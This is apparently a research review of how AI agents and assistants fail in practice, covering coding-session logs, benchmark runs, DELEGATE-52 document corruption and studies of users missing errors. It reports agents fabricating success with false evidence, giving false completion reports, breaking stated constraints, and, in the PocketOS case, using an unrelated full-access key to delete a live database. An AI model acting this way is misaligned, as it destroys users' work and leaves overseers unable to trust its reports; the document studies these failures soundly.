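Of the 11 serious episodes, only one mainly affected code, while five affected outside systems and four affected the project as a whole. Agents published a release without confirmation, or rewrote a repository's history and deleted work that the developer hadn't yet saved there. Mistakes like these are harder to reverse because they affect things the editor's undo button doesn't control.

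Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,870. At that rate, a developer who starts ten sessions every working day would see one about every nine months. This estimate is rough because severity was the least reliable label. When Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis of 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, the share of hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2%, which suggests that it is rare, although the true figure could be much higher than the estimate here. They also warn against taking the low figure as proof that agents are safe, because developers were watching and stepped in. Someone who leaves an agent to work alone doesn't have that protection.

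### Editors, command lines and changes over time

Developers objected about once in every 8 messages in editors and once in every 20 on the command line. The command line looks much safer by this measure partly because people there tend to hand over larger tasks, so each message covers more work. The published percentages imply a much smaller gap per session, with about 0.85 episodes in editors and 0.68 on the command line.

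The kinds of failure differ more clearly. The table gives the share of episodes in each setting that carried each label.

| Symptom | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Broken constraint | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread intent | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| False completion report | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Faulty implementation | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Unrequested extra work | 11.5% | 7.8% |
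| Faulty command | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Damage also spread further on the command line than in editors. Of the command-line episodes with damage, 31% affected the whole project, for example by putting the wrong page on a live website, and 8% affected outside systems. In editors, the shares were 13% and 2%. The two groups used different agents for different tasks, so developers can't tell from this comparison whether switching to an editor would help.

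Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per hundred messages fell by a little under one each month. Faulty implementations, wrong diagnoses and unrequested extra work made up a shrinking share of episodes, while broken constraints and false completion reports made up a growing share. Agents did not necessarily break constraints more often than before, because there were fewer episodes per message overall.

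The share of broken constraints grew both in editors and on the command line. The evidence for a rise in false completion reports is weaker, because the increase isn't statistically significant in either setting alone. These reports are more common on the command line, and the later months contain more command-line sessions, so the shift toward command-line use could explain part of the overall rise.

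Tang and colleagues suggest that training may be responsible for both trends. Model developers can automatically test whether code runs and reward the model when it does. They have a harder time scoring whether an agent kept a change small when asked, or described its work honestly. This explanation is plausible and resembles Kalai and colleagues' explanation for invented facts, but it can't be tested with the session logs.

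### Reports of success that are false

Chat assistants can also report changes they haven't made, as GPT-5.1 did in the web page sessions, but a user can check by comparing two answers. An agent's report may cover hours of work across many files, and the user often reads the report to avoid going through those files.

In Tang and colleagues' logs, agents typically claimed to have finished work that was partial or unchecked. They reported that an upload had succeeded or that a button now worked, and the developer replied that this was wrong. More than a quarter of these episodes also involved a broken constraint, as when an agent said it had met a condition that it visibly hadn't met. The logs usually can't show whether the agent had seen evidence of the failure or just hadn't checked.

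The test runs are useful for studying these failures because they include what the agent saw. Zhao and colleagues used 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that a program scores by inspecting the final result. They ran seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three agent programs. Of the 1,794 usable runs, 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run, and two people then read the whole record and decided the final labels.

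Three steps were marked in every failed run: the one with the decisive error (median step 7), the one after which the agent never got back on course (median about step 12), and the one where a sign of failure first appeared (median about step 16). The typical failed run lasted 27 steps, so an agent often worked for a long time after the outcome was settled.

Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after this point of no recovery. In 24%, the agent spent most of the remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, and in 28% it mainly ran checks that could no longer change anything. In most of the rest, the agent either repeated an approach that had already failed or claimed success based on false evidence. A user watching the screen could mistake much of this for diligent work.

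In 92% of the successful runs, the agent responded to at least one sign of error while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of the failed runs. Mistakes alone didn't separate the two groups, since the agent also recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs.

In 26% of the failed runs, the agent fabricated success, meaning it claimed a result and supported it with false evidence. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the point of no recovery. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabrication is a response to failure, not a cause of it.

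The timing is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The point of no recovery is defined in hindsight, as the point after which no successful correction was observed. An agent that starts inventing results has usually stopped trying to get real ones, so the first invented result may itself mark that point. In some runs, the agent might have recovered if it had reported the problem instead.

The figure falls from 26% to about 17% when successful runs are included, so 26% is also not the chance that a message saying "done" is false. But this count leaves out honest mistakes, such as the folder with correct access rules in the wrong place, where an agent can falsely report success without inventing anything. All seven models now have more capable successors, which may do better or worse on this.

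Reading a run as it happens doesn't reliably show that it is failing either. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the first part of different runs and asked whether the agent had already passed the point where it could no longer recover. It caught 18.2% of the runs that had passed that point when it was given only the task's name, and 28.8% when it was also given the task's main requirements. Its warnings were usually right, but they seldom came before recovery had become impossible. A user who reads only the agent's final summary has much less information.

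### How an agent deleted a company's database

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder and its hosting provider, Railway, both published accounts, which agree on the main events.

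In Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder explains that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes. It ran into a problem with login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, roughly the online equivalent of a disk. This required an access key, a string of characters that works like a password, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses, but it also gave full control over everything in the account.

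The agent sent a single request, and nine seconds later the live database was gone. The backups that PocketOS relied on were in the same volume and seemed to have gone too. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the businesses had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

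Railway recovered the data. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that Crane confirmed the recovery on the following Monday. Crane's own post, written about 30 hours after the deletion, still treats the data as lost, so people who share only that post overstate the permanent damage.

The two companies disagree about the access key. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a key could do. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower keys existed but admits that the broadest one was the easiest to create. He adds that a person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion request sent directly by a program took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to direct requests.

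Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy, and it listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of the cause, because the model generated it from a context that already included the deletion and Crane's question. The request the agent sent is much better evidence, and it shows that a written rule didn't prevent the deletion.

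The agent showed several of the symptoms from the session logs: it broke a constraint, did something nobody had requested and acted on an assumption it could have checked. If its key had controlled only web addresses, the same behaviour would have produced an error message. An agent's access can therefore matter as much as how often it makes mistakes.

### Agents in other kinds of work

For office work outside software, there is much less evidence on agents that change files, and most of it comes from news reports. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that William Baude of the University of Chicago had asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. He later recovered the files through Dropbox. According to Tom's Hardware's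 *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped the finished version of a whole season of a TV show. Like other published cases, these can't show how often such damage happens.

Some of the symptoms probably carry over from coding to other work. A request to shorten one paragraph limits what the assistant should change, just as a request for a small code change does, and anyone preparing a talk could have asked the developer's question about slide 2. In the GDPval tests, some models promised a file and then didn't provide it, which closely resembles a false completion report. The percentages may not carry over, because code often fails when someone runs it, which exposes a false report quickly, while a contract with a missing clause opens and prints normally, so a false report about it can go unnoticed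 for longer.

The harm may also be harder to reverse outside software development. Developers routinely keep earlier versions of their code, which helps explain why they could easily reverse most of the damage recorded in the logs. An agent that reorganises a shared folder or edits a spreadsheet may be changing the only copy.

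## Errors that build up over long pieces of work

When an agent edits the only copy of a document, its mistakes carry over into every later edit. If a spreadsheet loses a row on Monday and nobody notices, the totals the agent calculates later that week will be wrong. Most of the tests described so far score a single finished result, so they can't measure how much damage builds up when a model works on the same document many times.

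Laban, Schnabel and Neville at Microsoft Research built a test for such errors, DELEGATE-52, and published it in April 2026 in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. It covers 310 work settings in 52 professional domains, including accounting, genealogy, crystallography and music notation. Each setting has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and usually five to ten editing tasks that someone in that line of work might hand over. Each setting also has 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of other files on the same subject that the model doesn't need, since real work folders tend to contain such files.

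### Making an edit and then reversing it

Researchers normally need a correct version of an edited document to score it against, and experts would have had to write thousands of these. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing every edit with its reverse. A perfect model would restore the original document after each pair, so a program only has to compare the final document with the original.

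One of the accounting documents is the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model has to split the ledger into separate files, one for each category of expense. In a new session, it has to merge those files into a single ledger in date order, with no record of the first session and no indication that it is reversing earlier work. If it leaves out a train ticket when it splits the ledger, the ticket will be missing from the category files and therefore from the merged ledger.

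These two edits make one round trip, or two interactions. The next round trip starts from the merged ledger, with any mistakes still in it, and uses a different edit, such as converting the amounts to euros. A full run is ten round trips, or 20 interactions. The Hack Club ledger has ten edits, so each one comes up once, but settings with fewer edits repeat some.

Each domain has its own scoring program, which extracts the contents of both versions and compares them. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg does not. General-purpose comparisons, including asking a model to judge the damage, agreed only moderately with these scores.

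### How much the documents lost

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models, whose scores fell by half on average by the end of a run. The scores of the three best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, fell by an average of about 25%. The scoring programs give more weight to some parts of a document than to others, so a 25% loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong.

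The table shows the scores of five models, where 100 is an undamaged document. The fourth column gives the score predicted from the first score, and the last column gives the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20 interactions | Prediction for 20 at a constant loss rate | Runs with a severe error by the end |
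|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 56 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 39 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 41 | 72% |

The researchers called a model ready for a domain if it still scored at least 98 after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, was ready in 11 of the 52 domains. Python was the only domain where most models were ready (17 of 19). Someone who has watched a model edit Python code without trouble may therefore expect too much of it with a ledger or a recipe.

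The models generally did better on structured, repetitive files than on ordinary prose. Like Tang and colleagues, Laban and colleagues suspect that models get better training on work that a program can check. Neither study tested this, though it would explain Python's position fairly well.

### What a short trial can show

GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored almost the same after one round trip, at 91.5 and 91.1. If each model lost the same share of its remaining score on every round trip, after ten GPT-5 would have about 41 points (0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.41) and Kimi K2.5 about 39 (0.911¹⁰ ≈ 0.39).

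GPT-5 actually scored 48.3 and Kimi K2.5 scored 64.1. Both did better than predicted, and Kimi K2.5 finished almost 16 points ahead, although it was predicted to finish slightly behind. Over the last nine round trips, GPT-5 lost an average of about 7% of its remaining score each time and Kimi K2.5 lost about 4%, a difference that their first scores did not indicate.

All five models in the table scored higher than predicted, probably in part because an average hides differences between documents. Suppose half the documents lose nothing in any round trip and the other half lose 17% each time. The average after one round trip is 91.5, the same as GPT-5's, but after ten it is about 58 rather than 41, because half the documents still score 100.

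Repeating the same edit probably also slowed the decline. In a smaller experiment with one setting per domain, GPT-5.4 had a final score of 87.1 when it made and reversed the same edit ten times, and 66.9 when the edits varied. A person who uses a model for one recurring job may therefore see less damage than in the main results, while someone who keeps asking for different changes to the same file may see more.

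The damage mostly came in large drops, although the constant-rate calculation also assumes small, steady ones. Laban and colleagues counted a round trip as a critical failure if it lowered the document's score by at least 10 points. Depending on the model, these failures caused 81% to 97% of all the losses. Round trips between these failures often left the document almost unharmed.

Critical failures lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by an average of 19.2 points per run. Only 38% of its runs had one, so the affected runs must have lost an average of about 50 points each. All the smaller losses together came to about 3 points per run. Few documents therefore scored near the final average of 80.9, since most had light damage and a minority lost about half their score.

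Severe errors this rare are easy to miss in a trial. On the first round trip, GPT-5 had a critical failure in 14.9% of runs and Kimi K2.5 in 18.5%, so GPT-5 looked slightly safer. By the end, the figures were 71.5% for GPT-5 and 61.3% for Kimi K2.5. Someone who tried GPT-5 for one round trip on one of these documents would have had an 85% chance of seeing no critical failure. With five unrelated documents, the chance of seeing none would still have been about 45% (0.851⁵).

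A short trial can still rule out a bad model. GPT-4o, which finished on 14.7, had already fallen to 45.6 after the first round trip, and the three models with the highest scores after one round trip were also the top three after ten. Choosing between two fairly good models takes much longer, and even the researchers, with hundreds of documents, couldn't have done it from the first round trip.

Stronger models also do more of their damage by getting items wrong than by leaving them out. For GPT-4o and the small GPT-5 Nano, missing items made up 70% to 73% of the loss. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they made up only 22% to 27%, and the rest came from items that were present but wrong. This analysis covers the 38 domains in which counting items makes sense. Wrong amounts in a ledger can be harder to notice than missing entries because they don't necessarily change its length.

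### Longer documents and irrelevant files

The length of a document matters more as the work goes on. In five domains whose documents are lists, such as calendars and playlists, Laban and colleagues cut a document of about 10,000 tokens down to several smaller sizes and asked GPT-5.4 to make the same edits to each. After two interactions, the 1,000-token versions scored 97.3 and the 10,000-token versions 90.1. After 20, they scored 91.4 and 59.9. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 after 20.

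Irrelevant files had a similar delayed effect. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.4 points after two interactions, from 94.3 to 94.7, but by 6.3 points after 20, from 71.5 to 77.8. Across the four models in this experiment, the final gain ranged from about 3 to 8 points. A user who attaches a whole project folder just in case may see no harm in the first answer and still end up with a worse document.

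In single round trips with GPT-5.2, edits that involved splitting and merging, as in the ledger example, tended to score lower, as did those that involved sorting items into categories. The relationship was weak and comes from one model. Scores varied more noticeably with the number of different operations in an edit, averaging 94.0 for edits with one operation and 82.6 for the few that combined five.

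The damage also continued beyond 20 interactions. In runs of 100, GPT-5.4's score fell below 60. The decline slowed in the second half but didn't level off.

### Why tools did not help

In the main test, the model had to write out the whole edited document each time, so it could change something in any line. An agent could in principle alter only the relevant lines, so Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models basic tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python programs.

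All four did worse, by about 6 points on average. GPT-5.4's final score fell from 71.5 to 68.3 and GPT-4.1's from 49.5 to 40.4. Scores fell even though the agents had the advantage of being able to leave irrelevant files unopened.

One reason may be that the agents often rewrote whole files instead of using the tools to make small changes. GPT-5.4 used programs for 45% of its edits and wrote the files out for 49%. GPT-4.1 used programs for only 10%. In VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content*, Laban said that models can't yet write reliable programs on the spot for so many kinds of file, so they rewrite the whole file instead. He recommends narrower tools, such as one that only moves entries within a ledger.

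The result is weaker evidence about commercial agents than it first appears, because the tool set lacked a simple command for replacing one passage without touching the rest. Many coding agents have one. An agent in the study could do the same with Python, but it had to write the program first. Laban and colleagues say their system was not optimised. They did show that access to files and code isn't enough to protect a document.

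### How far the results apply to real work

Reversing an edit can reveal damage, but it can't show whether the edit was done well. A model that carried out only part of an instruction might score higher because its edit was easier to reverse. To check how often this happened, the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 edits. It judged that models had attempted at least part of the instruction in 93.8% of them, including 16.7% where they attempted only part of it. The scores may therefore be slightly too high.

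Other features of the test probably make the damage look worse than it would be in ordinary use. Laban and colleagues chose edits that transform much of a document, because just adding a paragraph would be too easy to reverse. Most requests at work are smaller. A scoring program may also deduct points for a formatting slip that a person would ignore. The researchers inspected very low scores and corrected the programs when they found this problem, but they accept that some bias remains.

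The test also covers only cases where no human checks the document between edits. An accountant who split a ledger by category would probably open at least one of the files, and might notice a missing category before the next edit made the problem worse. The test doesn't compare the AI with humans either, so it can't show whether a person who had to retype a ledger 20 times would do better.

Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published in May 2026 after the study had attracted attention, calls DELEGATE-52 a stress test. It notes that the study didn't measure whether users completed their tasks or were satisfied, and that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checks and specialised tools. Microsoft sells such systems, so it has an interest in this reading, but most of these limits also appear in the original paper.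 Microsoft Research also stands by the main finding, with losses of roughly 19% to 34% for strong models.

Repeated copying alone doesn't seem to cause the damage. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) reports an experiment in which models passed a message along a chain, with instructions to preserve its content. After six steps, a strong model kept at least 97% of the information checked. The paper concludes that a message degrades only if the models have to transform it or if the model is weak. That fits DELEGATE-52, where every edit is a transformation. But the messages in the chain were short, often under 200 tokens, while the DELEGATE-52 documents had at least 2,000, so length could explain part of the difference.

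*DocOps* (2026), a newer test, has agents edit documents in their original file formats. Agents did substantially worse when a task had many dependent steps or required them to preserve the file's structure. This is useful support because the test doesn't depend on reversing edits, although it too has no user who could answer questions or correct mistakes along the way.

The DELEGATE-52 scores in the paper stop at models from March 2026. Newer models probably do better, because scores had been rising quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o finished at 14.7, and 16 months later GPT-5.4 reached 71.5. Laban told VentureBeat that models would soon approach perfect scores if this continued. He also called the test small compared with a large company's files and procedures, so a perfect score wouldn't show that a model is reliable on somebody's own documents.

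### When the instructions arrive bit by bit

DELEGATE-52 gives the model complete instructions, each in a fresh session. But people in a chat often ask for something, look at the answer and then mention a requirement they had forgotten or hadn't thought of. Adding requirements late can cause errors even when the task is short.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and three colleagues gave models the same tasks in two ways, with all the requirements in the first message or spread over several messages. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025), which summarises the results, reports that models did 39% worse on average when the requirements arrived gradually, and more than 60% worse on some tasks.

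The models tended to settle on an interpretation in the first few messages, before they had all the information. For example, a manager might ask for a summary of a report, get three pages of technical detail, and then explain that the summary is for the board, and later that it has to fit on one page. A model given this information at the start might have written something quite different, but this one has an unsuitable draft in its context and may keep adjusting it. In the experiment, models that had gone wrong struggled to recover even when a later message contained the correction.

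This may partly explain why GPT-5.1's corrections in the web page sessions made things worse after good first answers. It can't be the whole explanation, because some of the developers' corrections concerned things the screenshot had shown from the start.

Later studies agree that the problem exists and that models have the underlying ability. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the problem to a gap between what users express and what models understand. Adding a second model to turn the user's vague messages into explicit instructions before the first model answers recovered much of the lost performance. The paper also argues that larger models alone won't solve the problem.

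In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) instead trained models to answer a gradually revealed task as they would have answered the same task in one message, using each model's own single-message answers as a guide. After training, the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. These models were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but Chen and colleagues note that even the most advanced models show the same gap. If companies adopt this kind of training, the 39% figure could quickly go out of date.

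*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* used simulated conversations, so a real user might notice the misunderstanding sooner, or might confuse the model further. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, describes a model extracting data from a scientific text over four messages. By the third message, links between drugs and proteins were missing, and by the fourth, the model had left out data altogether.

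The guide also describes a document that combined two different research articles. All the models noticed that something was wrong when they got the document and the questions together, but some advanced models made things up when they got the questions after the document. These single examples don't show how often such failures happen, but they may explain why some users start a new conversation with one complete prompt once they know what they want.

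## Why users miss failures

Users have to notice that something is wrong before they can correct an answer or start again. Potts and Sudhof had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 label their 100,000 WildChat conversations to measure how often people openly react to a failure.

Potts and Sudhof report some kind of failure in 63% of the conversations. Of these failures, 79% were invisible, 12% were visible and 9% were mixed. They write that a company looking only for complaints and corrections would catch just 12% of failures. But the mixed conversations also contain a complaint, so 21% is a fairer figure, which still leaves nearly four in five undetected.

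### What the invisible failures look like

Most of the invisible failures fit one of three patterns. In the most common one, the user stops writing after an answer that doesn't settle the request.

In the second pattern, the model answers a different question from the one the user asked, but plausibly enough that the user doesn't object. For example, a manager might ask why sales fell in March and get a competent description of how sales changed from month to month. In the third pattern, the model gives a wrong answer that sounds certain, often with precise figures or realistic sources. The user accepts it and may build on it in the next message. Each of these patterns was more common than visible failure.

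Other patterns appear only in longer conversations. Sometimes the answers drift away from the original goal, as when a request for a short job advert gradually turns into general advice on recruitment. Sometimes the model contradicts itself without acknowledging it, for example by giving a notice period as 30 days and later as 60. In other conversations the model keeps producing nearly the same output after each correction, or a correction fixes only part of the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 could apply several labels to one conversation, and it often applied self-contradiction and false certainty together. It used the leftover category, for failures with no recognisable pattern, only 10 times.

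Users reacted more in some fields than in others. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, and Potts and Sudhof suggest this is because programmers can test an answer and are used to objecting when it fails. In creative writing, answers to the wrong question were especially common. A group of users may therefore complain rarely just because their work is hard to check.

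### Silence can mean several things

The 79% includes users who noticed the problem and left without mentioning it, so it isn't the share of failures that users missed. Others may have got enough from the answer or had to go to a meeting.

The labelling models also had trouble identifying this pattern. When Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 both read the conversations directly, they agreed only 49% of the time on whether the user had left with the problem unsolved. Agreement rose to 91% when they judged from the shared list of signals instead, though this doesn't show that the labels were right.

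A bigger problem is that 63% of the conversations contained only one user message. These users sent no second message in which they could have complained, so almost any failure there counts as invisible. In longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%.

Potts and Sudhof's percentages imply that most invisible failures come from single-message conversations, although Potts and Sudhof say otherwise. Of every 100 failures, 79 are invisible and 21 are not. In longer conversations, half the failures are invisible, so even if all 21 of the others occurred there, those conversations would contain only 21 invisible failures. At least 58 of the 79 invisible failures, or nearly three quarters, must therefore come from single-message conversations. For somebody who works through a task over several messages, the 50% rate is more relevant than the 79%.

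The 63% failure rate is also less certain than it looks, because the labels from different models matched less closely on what was wrong with an answer than on what the user did. Agreement between the labels was 0.49 on whether the answer contained a factual error and 0.70 on whether the user had corrected the AI, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Not all the conversations are about work. The ten most common subjects include gaming and lifestyle as well as software development and translation, and people may well let an error pass in a game that they would challenge in a contract. Both researchers also work for Bigspin AI, which works on monitoring AI products, so they have a commercial interest in showing that ordinary monitoring misses a lot. They have published their data and code, so others can check the analysis.

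Invisible failure is still a sizable problem. Even in the longer conversations, where people had a chance to object, half the failures drew no open reaction.

### Newer models fail less, but the rerun says little about users

Potts and Sudhof reran 2,000 old prompts, all from single-message conversations, on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. The new answers failed less than 10% of the time, compared with 41.7% for the original answers.

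The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the new answers, including its own. Potts and Sudhof think it could reliably find failures in the old conversations partly because it was much more capable than the models that had produced them. It had no such advantage over the newer models, and any error it couldn't recognise would have counted as a success.

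The 41.7% failure rate is also hard to reconcile with the 63% for the full collection. If all single-message conversations had failed at a rate of 41.7%, about 98% of the longer ones would have had to fail to bring the total up to 63%. That seems too high, so the smaller sample may not have been typical.

Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, which Potts and Sudhof take as evidence that the problem persists. But there was no user to reply, so the failures could hardly have been visible.

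The rerun gives some idea of what users now have to notice. The labelling models found that 3.7% of the old answers wandered off topic, and none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's did. The share of answers that went ahead when a clarifying question was needed fell from 39.5% to 21.7%, and the share resting on an unstated assumption fell from 15.8% to 10.0%. The share that delivered more than the user had asked for rose from 17.2% to 27.9%. Users of the newer model therefore get fewer obviously off-topic answers but more to read, and some of it still depends on a guess about what they wanted.

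### Skilled users run into more failures

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, found that people who are good with AI have more failures than people who are less skilled. They drew about 1,000 conversations per month from a larger version of WildChat, covering May 2023 to July 2025, and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the user's skill in each one.

The main analysis excluded two unusual groups of conversations. One consisted of more than 4,000 conversations built on an image-making prompt that went viral in 2023. The other seems to have come from somebody using the free service to run a chatbot in a gaming group. The table below compares the least and most skilled users in the remaining 20,969 conversations. Its last row is calculated from the others.

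| | Least skilled | Most skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty of the task, from 1 to 5 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of those failures that were visible | 12% | 59% |
| Share that were invisible | 86% | 22% |
| Share that were mixed | 2% | 19% |
| All conversations in which some failure drew no reaction | 21% | 26% |

Skilled users encounter more failures partly because they attempt harder tasks. Building a financial model over fifteen messages gives the assistant many more chances to go wrong than a request for a synonym does.

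Pushback explains most of the difference in how visible failures are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that 93% of the most skilled users worked with the assistant step by step, refining the request and questioning the output, compared with fewer than 1% of the least skilled. These skilled users object when they get a bad answer, which makes the failure visible. They also recovered at least partly from failures more often.

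The link between skill and visible failure partly results from how skill was rated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated users from the conversation alone, without test results or work history, using a list that counted refining an answer in the user's favour and passively accepting it against them. A user who complains is therefore more likely to get a high rating, and the complaint also makes the failure visible. Each rating also applies only to one conversation, so the same person could be rated highly skilled in one and unskilled in another.

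Potts and Sudhof also ran a statistical analysis that accounted for conversation length, task difficulty and subject. Skill still predicted both success and visible failure. Failures were less visible on harder tasks, which suggests that pushback and difficulty have opposite effects on visibility. The analysis can't remove the overlap in the ratings. It also counts a conversation as a success only if nothing went wrong, so one in which the user spots an error, has it corrected and gets an excellent result still counts as a failure.

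Skilled users reacted to a much larger share of the failures in their conversations, but they had so many more failures that about a quarter of their conversations still contained one they didn't react to (last row of the table). That is slightly more than for the least skilled users. The skilled users' tasks were also harder, so their uncaught errors may matter more.

### People who followed wrong instructions

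Logs don't record what a silent user is thinking, but researchers can learn more about it by watching people work. For *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024) watched 16 people who had little or no background in AI. Each person did four tasks in Microsoft PowerPoint and Excel, such as building an animated project timeline, and talked through what they were doing.

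For half the tasks, participants used an assistant that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. For the other half, they used one that could also look up passages in the software's manual and suggested better prompts. Both ran on GPT-4. The researchers worked out the right steps for each task in advance and scored the assistants' instructions against those steps. On the PowerPoint tasks, the plain assistant's instructions averaged 37.5% accuracy and the other's averaged 64.4%.

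After the PowerPoint tasks, 8 of the 16 people considered the plain assistant's help accurate, and 12 thought so of the better one. Nobody had completed a task, and the parts they did complete were mostly wrong, with average accuracy scores of 17% for the plain assistant and 31% for the better one. The unfinished tasks are not very surprising, because the sessions lasted only about an hour, including an interview. It is more worrying that so many people followed poor instructions and thought the instructions were good.

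One participant wanted a shape to move down a slide and back up in a zigzag. The plain assistant directed them to a "Zigzag" menu option, which PowerPoint doesn't have. The participant couldn't find it but went on trusting the assistant. They wondered why it was up to them to find the option, and later said they would doubt themselves "before doubting AI."

Users can notice that something has gone wrong without realising that the assistant is at fault. One participant had very good evidence of a failure but attributed it to their own inexperience. Others suspected that they had the wrong version of the software or had worded the prompt badly. More than half of the 16 participants couldn't match invented or mistaken instructions to anything on the screen, and only 3 recognised that a model's answers aren't always factual. People who blame themselves have no reason to complain to the model,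 so in a log this kind of failure could easily look as if the user had accepted the answer.

Users in a study by Khurana and colleagues seem to have had some sense of which assistant was better, without being able to say which instructions were wrong. On the PowerPoint tasks, 14 people trusted the better assistant and only 4 trusted the plain one, a statistically significant difference, and 9 people began to doubt the plain assistant during the session. The accuracy ratings also favored the better assistant (12 against 8), though a study of 16 people is too small to show whether a difference of that size is due to chance. Khurana and colleagues therefore go further than their results allow when they conclude that users couldn't tell the better assistant from the worse one.

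Many participants said they trusted the assistant because of how its answers looked. They liked that it used plain English and numbered steps, and that it always had a reply that matched the question, whereas Siri often did not.

*The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023) connects this kind of trust with earlier research in psychology. People tend to be more confident that information is accurate when it is easy to process, and that confidence leads them to spend less time thinking and to change their minds less often. This may be a tolerable shortcut with human writing, since a person who writes clearly about pensions often knows something about them. But a model's wrong answers are usually as well written as its right ones, so good writing is little evidence that an answer is correct. This is still a theory about how people read model output, and the paper calls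 for experiments on how an answer's length and complexity affect people's judgement of it.

### When people say they check

Noticing an error also depends on looking for it. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly. They described 936 occasions when they had used it and said whether they had thought critically about each task, which could mean setting a clear goal, improving the prompt, or checking or adapting the output.

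Participants said they had thought critically on 59% of the occasions studied. For each task, they rated their confidence in the AI from 1 to 5, and each extra point was associated with roughly half the odds of critical thinking. For a person with a 60% chance of thinking critically, one more point would correspond to a chance of about 43%. People who were more confident in their own ability to do the task, or to judge the output, reported more critical thinking. General trust in AI made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for these task-by-task ratings.

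Participants gave some reasons in their written answers. Of the 319, 83 said they trusted or relied on the AI for the task, often because it had done well before, and 55 thought the task too trivial to need much thought. Another 58 said they had difficulty inspecting the output, for instance because they didn't know the subject. Lack of time came up in 44 answers. A sales representative said they had little time to think about what the AI produced because they could lose their job if they missed the daily quota. Eleven people thought checking was somebody else's responsibility. One of them wrote marketing campaigns and left the verification to another part of the team.

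Some of these reasons are sensible. An AI that has corrected a hundred emails properly will probably manage the next one, and few people would want to spend ten minutes checking a social media post that takes two minutes to write. But some participants trusted the AI too much, believing that its information was always true or that its output would always match the sources it referred to.

In 55% of the cases where people rated the effort of evaluating and quality checking, they said it took less effort with AI than without it, and in 16% they said it took more. But many of the scientists in Anthropic's interviews complained that checking used up the time they had saved. Everyday office tasks may be easier to check than research. Lee and colleagues instead suggest that people who trust AI put too little effort into evaluating it. Their survey can't show which explanation is right.

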